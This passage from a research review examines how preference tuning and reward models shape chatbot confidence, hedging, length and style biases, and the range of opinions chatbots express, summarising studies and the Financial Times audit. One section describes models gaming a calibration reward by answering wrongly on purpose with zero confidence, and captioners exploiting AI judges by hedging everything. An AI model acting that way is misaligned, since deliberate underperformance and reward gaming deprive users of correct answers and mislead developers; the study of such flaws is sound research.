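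The repaired DeBERTa model still scored most direct wrong answers above hedged ones. In a related experiment with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, removing the confidence directions completely from Skywork-Llama-8B lowered the correlation between the label it favoured and the correctness of the answer from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left the correlation intact. Those directions apparently carried useful information as well as bias. The same approach failed against sycophancy because reducing agreement with users' mistakes also reduced agreement when users were right, or did other damage. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots against the repaired reward models, so it is unknown how much more such chatbots would hedge.

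### Length and house style

Raters and reward models also respond to features that have little to do with content. Movva and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points with length held constant.

Length used to be the best-known bias of this sort, and developers' attempts to remove it have partly overcorrected. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers of about 170 words, then with the same right answers padded to about 480 words. The older DeBERTa model picked the short right answer 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the padded one 84% of the time. The four newer models picked the right answer less often when it was padded. AllenAI's fell from 81% to 56%, and removing a "length direction" brought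 it back up to 76%.

The newer models may not favour short answers everywhere. On the more varied texts of RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27. A bias towards either short or long answers could affect how much of a debate users see, because explaining several sides of an issue takes more words than giving a verdict. Whether users would see more or less of the debate cannot be determined from mathematics problems.

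In the style test, Fein and colleagues examined whether reward models favour the writing of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with the reward. They repeated this for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, either positive or negative. These larger correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. If many developers use the same reward models, this could push their chatbots towards a common style, which would reduce variety in wording whether or not it reduced variety in opinion.

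### Measuring calibration

To see how expected calibration error works in practice, suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of the answers and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, and weighting them by the number of answers gives

$$\frac{60}{100} \times 20 + \frac{40}{100} \times 5 = 14 \text{ points}$$

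On average the model is overconfident by only 10 points (78% confidence against 68% accuracy), because its slight underconfidence in the second group offsets part of its overconfidence in the first. Calibration error does not allow such offsets. But if the model stated 68% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, even though its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

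The result also depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence. They can read the probability that the model gives to the word or letter of its answer, ask it for a number, or interpret its hedges. These measures can disagree because the stated number and the hedges are generated text, and nothing in the way a model generates text makes its wording match the probability. For example, a model can give option B a probability of 55% and still write "The answer is B". The probability can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has settled on B in its reasoning, B is almost certain to be the next letter when it writes its final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was.

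Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement between repeated answers, hedging words and stated numbers. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and answer agreement but improved that of hedging words and stated numbers. A study of token probabilities, such as the one by Slocum and colleagues, can therefore find that training harms calibration while a study of wording finds the opposite. Hedges are also vague. When English-speaking annotators estimated the confidence that each hedge conveyed, the ranges they gave averaged 23 percentage points wide.

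### Chatbots before and after tuning

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared three stages in the GPT-3 family. When prompted to indicate their confidence, the base and instruction-tuned models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, because these models predate the widespread use of training on automatically checked answers.

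Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The scores were spread out before preference tuning but clustered near the top afterwards, both in a Llama 3 model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for RLHF) and in a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO.

The effect on calibration was less clear. Leng and colleagues describe PPO as making it worse, but in their main results the calibration error fell in 13 of 24 comparisons and rose in 11. One reason for the mixed results is that accuracy often improved. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 went from 55% to 74% correct, and its calibration error dropped from 44 points to 26. Accuracy and error add up to nearly 100 in both cases, which suggests that the model stated almost total confidence both times. Its calibration improved because it made fewer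 mistakes, and there was no sign that it expressed doubt more readily.

To correct the reward model's bias towards high confidence, the researchers trained it further on four versions of each comparison, pairing both the winning and the losing answer with a high and a low confidence score. They trained it to score winning answers higher when the stated confidence was high, and losing answers higher when it was low. The share of losing answers for which the model scored the high-confidence version higher fell from 94% to 38%.

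Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the stated confidence $s$ (on a scale from 0 to 1), scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent ones. The reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs are reversed. On the common-sense questions, Llama 3's calibration error was 17 points with ordinary PPO, 12 with the first method and 5 with the second, at about the same accuracy.

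Both methods treat the answer that raters would prefer as the one that deserves confidence. This is a reasonable approximation for factual questions. But if the question were whether schools should require uniforms, the chatbot would learn to express the most confidence in the most popular answer, which could worsen the problem this report examines. Leng and colleagues did not test such questions.

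Some preference tuning increases hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used DPO to tune a model that describes images, with comparisons labelled by another AI model. On three benchmarks, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98%, from 77% to 100% and from 11% to 55%. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, penalizes frequent hedging because a captioner can exploit its AI judge by hedging everything. It allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty and cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional hedge.

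Reward models can also learn to prefer hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained one on comparisons whose winning answers happened to contain more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Preference tuning therefore has no fixed bias towards certainty, and developers can change the direction of the effect by changing the comparisons.

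### Rewards for right answers also encourage guessing

Overconfidence may come from training on checkable questions as well as from human preferences. This training typically gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the answer sounds. "I don't know" also earns 0, so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The training used no human preferences. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and calibration error fell from 53 points to 37. But the remaining error equaled the share of wrong answers, and confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (0.50 on the second measure above). Both results are what we would expect if the model always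 claimed 100% confidence. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 40 points to 46.

The Qwen experiment therefore shows that right-or-wrong rewards alone can produce extreme overconfidence, which can spread to questions outside the training set. The older GPT-3 and Llama 2 comparisons suggest that preference tuning can also produce overconfidence without such rewards. In chatbots trained with both, either could be responsible.

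Damani and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty based on the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, it gets 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it gets 0.84 and −0.36, for an average of 0.36, which is the most it can achieve. In general, honest confidence earns an average of $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

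With this reward, calibration error on the training task fell to 3 points, and accuracy was 62%, one point lower than with ordinary training. On the other sets of questions, calibration error was 21 points, about half the base model's.

### How models can game a reward for confidence

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that some versions of this two-part reward encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and under the Brier-based reward it scores exactly 0. The version that Damani and colleagues used avoids this problem because an honest attempt always scores more than 0 on average. But if a developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being correct scores $2p^2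 - p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier penalty | With the penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On questions with some of the supporting text removed, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Users might prefer that to a wild guess, but on one set of difficult mathematics problems the model stopped giving right answers altogether, even to easier problems that it had previously solved about half the time. On another mathematics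 set, the doubled penalty did almost no damage, so a developer might not notice the flaw in testing.

They also proved which rewards cannot be gamed this way and arranged several of them by whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, consistent with the Qwen2.5-7B result.

A simpler option is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 on competition mathematics cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined to answer 34% of the problems. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made it decline every problem. Developers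 who want people to find their chatbots helpful have a reason to avoid such a high penalty.

All these rewards need an answer key, so developers cannot use them on questions of value, such as whether schools ought to require uniforms.

### Hedging in leading commercial models

Mohamadi and colleagues also told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and could decline to answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 99%. The instructions alone did little to stop the models from answering. They typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

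More recent models can hedge on request, but their choice of hedge says little about how confident they are. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The study estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers and checking how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. A model that used "perhaps" differently from people would still pass the test if it used the word consistently.

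Most phrases expressed nearly the same level of confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between phrases was only 8% of their average confidence, and in GPT-5 it was 16%, even though confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedging phrase it uses. Because the models were instructed to hedge when uncertain, the results don't show how often they do so unprompted.

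These tests do not identify the cause of overconfidence in commercial chatbots, because they used public reward models rather than the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Outsiders can measure how often a commercial chatbot hedges, but they cannot test whether a private reward model scores the same answer differently with and without a hedge. Similarly, Fein and colleagues thought it plausible that public reward models also favour or penalise the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they could not check without access to those models' token probabilities.

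## Comparisons of the range of opinion before and after tuning

Tuned models usually give a narrower range of answers than their base models. Preference tuning does not always cause this narrowing, though, and some tuned models' answers vary about as much as people's do. Dierking and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that one-sided training can cause it. They trained models towards one side of everyday value disagreements and tracked what happened to the other side.

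### Training a model towards one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The dilemmas cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and deference to authority versus equal standing. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised training (showing the model the desired answer) on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. To see whether the effects spread to new topics, they kept every question about work and family out of training, along with a third of the remaining questions.

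They then tested each model in three ways. They asked a neutral question to find its default stance. To measure steerability, they told the model to answer according to a stated principle and counted a question only if the model followed both opposing principles, so a model that always picks the same answer scores zero. To measure recognition, they asked which answer matched a principle, again for both principles.

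The table gives the results for Llama after supervised training and after a later repair described below. Another AI model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
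| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default stance in free text | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Follows instructions in free text | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The default collapsed early in the first pass through the training questions. Steerability had dropped to 27% after 48 of the 1,300 to 1,500 updates. The effect was just as severe on work and family, where the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time and followed both instructions on only 1% of questions.

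Steerability fell much less when the models answered in their own words. When told to take the opposite side, Llama scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 after, so it still leaned the way it was told. People mostly read prose from chatbots, so the multiple-choice results probably overstate the drop in steerability that users would notice. But the models' default position shifted strongly in prose, even though training used only multiple-choice questions.

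With RLHF, a weaker KL penalty produced a larger shift. Llama chose the trained side 52% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ (the paper uses the inverse, $1/\beta$), 69% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 90% at $\beta = 0.02$. These figures are rougher than those for supervised training because many of the RLHF models put most of their probability on something other than the two answer letters.

DPO made the default almost completely one-sided at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$ but fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$. A model with a one-sided default can therefore still take the other side on request if the penalty is strong enough.

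Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. Under the weakest penalty, the 75–25 split produced as strong a default as unanimity (93% versus 92%), which fits the earlier argument that training magnifies majorities. The 55–45 split produced 70%, well below the near-total dominance the formula predicts. The reward models had barely learned this narrow preference. Their median score gap between the two answers was at most 0.01, whereas a perfect fit to a 55–45 split would give 0.2.

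### Whether the model cannot or will not take the other side

On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify which answer fit the requested principle. On a smaller share, it identified that answer but still gave its usual one.

The collapsed Llama models then received further training in which they only had to match answers to principles, without adopting either side. This brought steerability back to 95% and left their default mostly unchanged. The lost ability was evidently easy to restore, but the matching prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so part of the gain may be transfer between two similar tasks. The further training also damaged some models' prose, and in one of the twelve runs only 21% of the free-text answers were usable.

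Results on real survey questions fit the recognition explanation less well. The researchers took 719 political questions from the Pew Research Center on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposing answers, and trained models towards one group. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, yet recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so something other than lost recognition must have made these models harder to steer. Even so, recognition training raised steerability to 66%.

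### Choosing the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep training from collapsing the default. The developer chooses a target $q$, which sets how often each stance should appear, and training penalises departures from it. If $p_\pi$ is the mix of stances that the model expresses and $\gamma$ is the strength of the new penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

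The best policy expresses stance $s$ with probability

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}}\; q(s)^{\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the mix that ordinary training would produce. Take the 55–45 preference for school uniforms, which ordinary training at $\beta = 0.1$ turns into 88% support. With a 50–50 target, a penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ brings support down to 73%, and $\gamma = 1$ brings it down to 54.5%. The penalty changes only how often each stance appears. Among answers that support uniforms, training still favours the ones with the highest reward, so the developer doesn't have to give up clarity or politeness to get a balanced mix.

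Soft Preference Learning, described earlier, can reproduce the split of opinion among raters. This method instead lets the developer set the split independently of the raters, so someone has to decide what the right split is.

A judge model picks out the questions relevant to the chosen dimension and rates the stance of each answer, and training compares a running tally of the ratings with the target. The researchers tried this in two preliminary runs, rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target mix for another. In the first run, the model chose the rewarded side 97% of the time, up from 43%, and its divergence from the target mix on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the two dimensions overlapped.

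The tally pools answers to different questions, so it can look balanced even when the answers to each question are one-sided. A chatbot could meet a 50–50 target for deference to authority by always siding with the head teacher on uniforms and with the pupils on homework.

### How researchers measure the range of answers

Suppose 40% of the public strongly support school uniforms, 30% support them, 20% oppose them and 10% strongly oppose them. The table compares the public with two imaginary chatbots that answer the same question many times.

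| Who answers | Split (%) | Effective number of answers | Chance that two answers match | Share of answers that would have to change to match the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.6 | 30% | 0% |
| Narrow chatbot | 90, 10, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 82% | 50% |
| Reversed chatbot | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3.6 | 30% | 40% |

The effective number is $e^H$, where $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier. It equals 4 when four answers are equally common and 1 when only one ever appears. The last column gives the total variation distance. The reversed chatbot's answers are exactly as varied as the public's but still misrepresent public opinion, so a measure of spread alone can't establish that a model reflects people's views.

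All these measures compare whole answers. A chatbot that gave every user the same fair summary of both sides would have an effective number of 1, the lowest possible, although each user would read about both. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of the public's viewpoints that a single answer includes.

### Survey answers from base and tuned models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which found that base models' answers matched American survey results more closely than tuned models' answers did.

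In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy to separate two abilities that earlier studies had mixed together. In one test, a model answered repeatedly in its own words as if it were a survey participant, and a judge model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In the other, the model estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. They ran both tests for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

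| Model | Own answers, base → tuned | Estimates of the public, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% → 45.8% | 23.6% → 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% → 37.2% | 27.8% → 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% → 42.7% | 22.3% → 18.5% |

Spreading the answers evenly over the four options, regardless of the question, would have given an error of 27.1%, which is lower than the tuned models' error. The base models did only about as well as the even split on this measure, but clearly better on one that gives credit for near misses. The tuned models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, measured by pairs of adjacent words, even though the researchers had turned up the randomness.

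Yet the tuned versions of the two larger models estimated public opinion better than their base versions did. Claude Opus 4.6, for which no base version is available, had the lowest error, at 14.2%. Tuning evidently preserves a model's knowledge of public disagreement, or even makes it easier to elicit, while removing most of that disagreement from the model's own answers. A chatbot may estimate well how the public divides on a tax, yet give nearly the same opinion of the tax every time it is asked.

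These comparisons reflect all the training between the base and final models, including supervised training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. They also required tuned models to play survey participants, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

### Tuned models that are not too narrow

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* disputes that narrowness is built into language models. It divides how often two answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. The narrow chatbot in the table above would have a ratio of 82 to 30, or about 2.7. A ratio below 1 means the model varies more than people do.

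The study tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the study compared the models' answers with those of real members of that group. Three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level. The clear cases of too much variety were in programming, where both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did.

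On this evidence, tuning often but not always narrows the range of opinion, and the narrowing seems to be reversible. After training on about 3,000 human survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Training on fewer answers could make the ratio worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.2.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model was trained directly on the percentages in Pew surveys. Its average distance from public opinion on questions it had not seen fell from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. How well the improvement carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. On unrelated tasks, the trained models remained coherent and useful, but their answers changed unpredictably.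 Making a model more representative in one respect can also make it worse in another. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the point in training at which a model's answers lose their variety. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. With each copy, they generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

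They measured the variety in meaning of the 16 answers as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and close to 1 if the texts have little in common. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

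| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −62 | −38 | not used |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Think, which reasons at length before it answers, had lost most of its variety before preference tuning began. Its supervised examples came from just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety after supervised training, but then lost more of it during DPO. The two models ended up with nearly the same variety. Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore what it had lost. The models trained only by reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model, but they were much worse at following instructions and at school mathematics.

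This weakens the case that preference tuning is the main cause, at least in this family of models. But raters' preferences may still have had some influence. The supervised examples came from chatbots that had themselves gone through post-training, so some of their raters' tastes may have reached Olmo through those examples. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this.

The wording of the answers often became more varied as their meaning converged. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader comparing two of its stories could easily overestimate how different they were.

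On some tasks, the lost variety consisted mainly of mistakes. The researchers checked this by measuring variety again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained in one programming test, but 83% remained in a test of following precise instructions, which means that the models had narrowed even among good answers. This check isn't possible on questions of value. On PRISM, the set of conversations about values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning. A program that looks for contradictions still found many between Think's answers, although these could reflect either a range of opinions or incoherence. Instruct's answers contradicted each other less. Karouzos and colleagues point out that such measures can show that answers have converged, but not which viewpoints have disappeared.

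### Similarity between companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different companies' chatbots favour similar answers, so people who use different chatbots may still see much the same thing. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 on the cosine scale described above. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases when describing a phone case.

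Much of the similarity in those scores comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic, a length and a chatty style. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, which used a setting intended to increase variety. The gap indicates that the convergence is real, though smaller than the raw scores suggest.

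The original study also had no human comparison. In its data, 90% of answers to a request for a metaphor about time used a river. This may not indicate collapse, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

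*Artificial Hivemind* did not compare base and tuned versions, so it can't attribute the similarity to preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on other models' output, as possible causes. Most of their requests were creative, and chatbots that respond similarly to those might still differ on political questions such as taxes. However, the shared forecasting errors described earlier suggest that the similarity probably extends beyond creative requests.

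### When users ask for another view

A chatbot that favours one side by default can still give the public a mix of views if it adapts to what users ask for. Dierking and colleagues compare this to an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Suppose a chatbot supports school uniforms in 88% of its ordinary answers, but a fifth of users ask for the case against them and always get it. The share of all answers in favour then falls to about 70%. If the chatbot ignored those requests, the share would stay at 88%.

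The DPO results show that a chatbot's ability to present opposing views depends on how it was trained. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer as members of particular groups. The differences between groups were about twice as large as in the real survey for tuned models, and about 70% as large for base models. Someone who asks a tuned chatbot how conservatives see an issue may therefore get an exaggerated answer. The controlled experiments also used unusually forceful steering instructions, which told the model to follow the principle without exception, and users are likely to give milder ones.

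Rewording a request can somewhat reduce how often models give the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors, sometimes adding an instruction such as to avoid what most language models would write. Under the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

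None of these studies measured how often people ask for other views. Those who would benefit most from asking may be the least likely to ask, since a user who has never come across a serious argument against uniforms has little reason to request one. A chatbot could remove the need to ask by covering several viewpoints in its first answer. However, in a 2026 benchmark cited by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that tuned models underrepresent the range of views people hold on open questions of opinion.

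## Audits of which opinions reward models and chatbots favour

A chatbot that repeats one opinion will shift the public's average view only if that opinion differs from what people already think. Researchers have measured this difference by comparing the opinions that reward models and chatbots favour with people's answers to surveys.

### Reward models and demographic groups

A reward model doesn't answer questions, but it can score every possible answer to one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used this to find out whose opinions seven public reward models favour. The method turns the scores $r_c$ for the answers to a survey question into shares that add up to 1:

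$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{r_k}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores four answers about school uniforms, from strong support to strong opposition, at 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These scores convert to shares of 45.5%, 27.6%, 16.7% and 10.2%. Elle then measured the distance between these shares and a group's real answers, divided it by the largest possible distance, and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. For answers with a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale. If the public splits 40–30–20–10, as in the earlier example, the distance is 0.09 out of a possible 3 steps, and the alignment is 0.97.

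Elle applied this to OpinionQA, a set of 493 Pew survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups, and to PRISM. The choice of reward model mattered most. On PRISM, alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B model to 0.732 for Beaver. Yet the models ranked the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship.

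The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme ideologies poorly. The close match with less educated people is surprising if reward models simply absorb their raters' opinions, since the InstructGPT raters were mostly university graduates.

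Part of the shared ranking may result from how alignment is measured. A reward model with no preference would give each of the four answers 25% and still reach an alignment of 0.83 with the public in the example. It would score even higher with a group whose members were evenly divided. Reward models with weak preferences could therefore all appear to favour the same divided groups.

High alignment also doesn't guarantee a representative chatbot. The formula for the shares assumes that tuning starts from a neutral model and uses $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a chatbot tuned on the example's scores would strongly support uniforms 99.3% of the time, and its alignment with the public would fall from 0.97 to 0.67.

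Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer that stated the group's trait. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without these prompts. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### The Financial Times audit

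In March 2026 the Financial Times published John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which compared chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and political beliefs. All the chatbots pulled people away from the extremes. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held on average even when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

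Burn-Murdoch's analysis simulated changes in opinion rather than measuring them in real users. According to James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), language models played the users, and half of them received political views taken from the survey. These simulated users discussed political subjects with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new position by giving 80% weight to the original view and 20% to the chatbot's position.

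If the chatbot takes the same position with everyone, this is the opening example's pull towards a fixed point, which shrinks the spread of opinion by a fifth wherever that point lies. The method therefore assumes that users converge, but the audit can show what positions the chatbots take and how much these change with the user.

If a chatbot moves a fraction $k$ of the way from its default position to the user's, the spread falls by $20(1-k)$%. That is 10% if the chatbot goes halfway and zero if it agrees with the user completely. The spread would grow only if the chatbot expressed more extreme views than the user does.

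Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20% weight. The study in *Science* that Burn-Murdoch cites for it tested models that were instructed to persuade people, which chatbots normally are not. This casts doubt on the size of the estimated effect but not its direction, since a weight of 5% would still reduce the spread by 5%. A more serious objection is that a language model playing a voter may not respond as a voter would. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That goes too far, given the test with known politics, but a chatbot that agrees with users could still make them surer of their views, which would not show up in an average of positions.

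Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), tested how personalisation affects ChatGPT's answers to questions about elections. Just before the American midterms, 160 real users asked the same questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past chats switched on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, switching memory on moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate or party outright.

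*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post, criticises the political scale in the Financial Times charts, pointing out that it puts much of the American public at the far left. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the underlying data exaggerated differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a move towards the centre of the chart may not be a move towards views most people would call moderate.

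### Moderate on average

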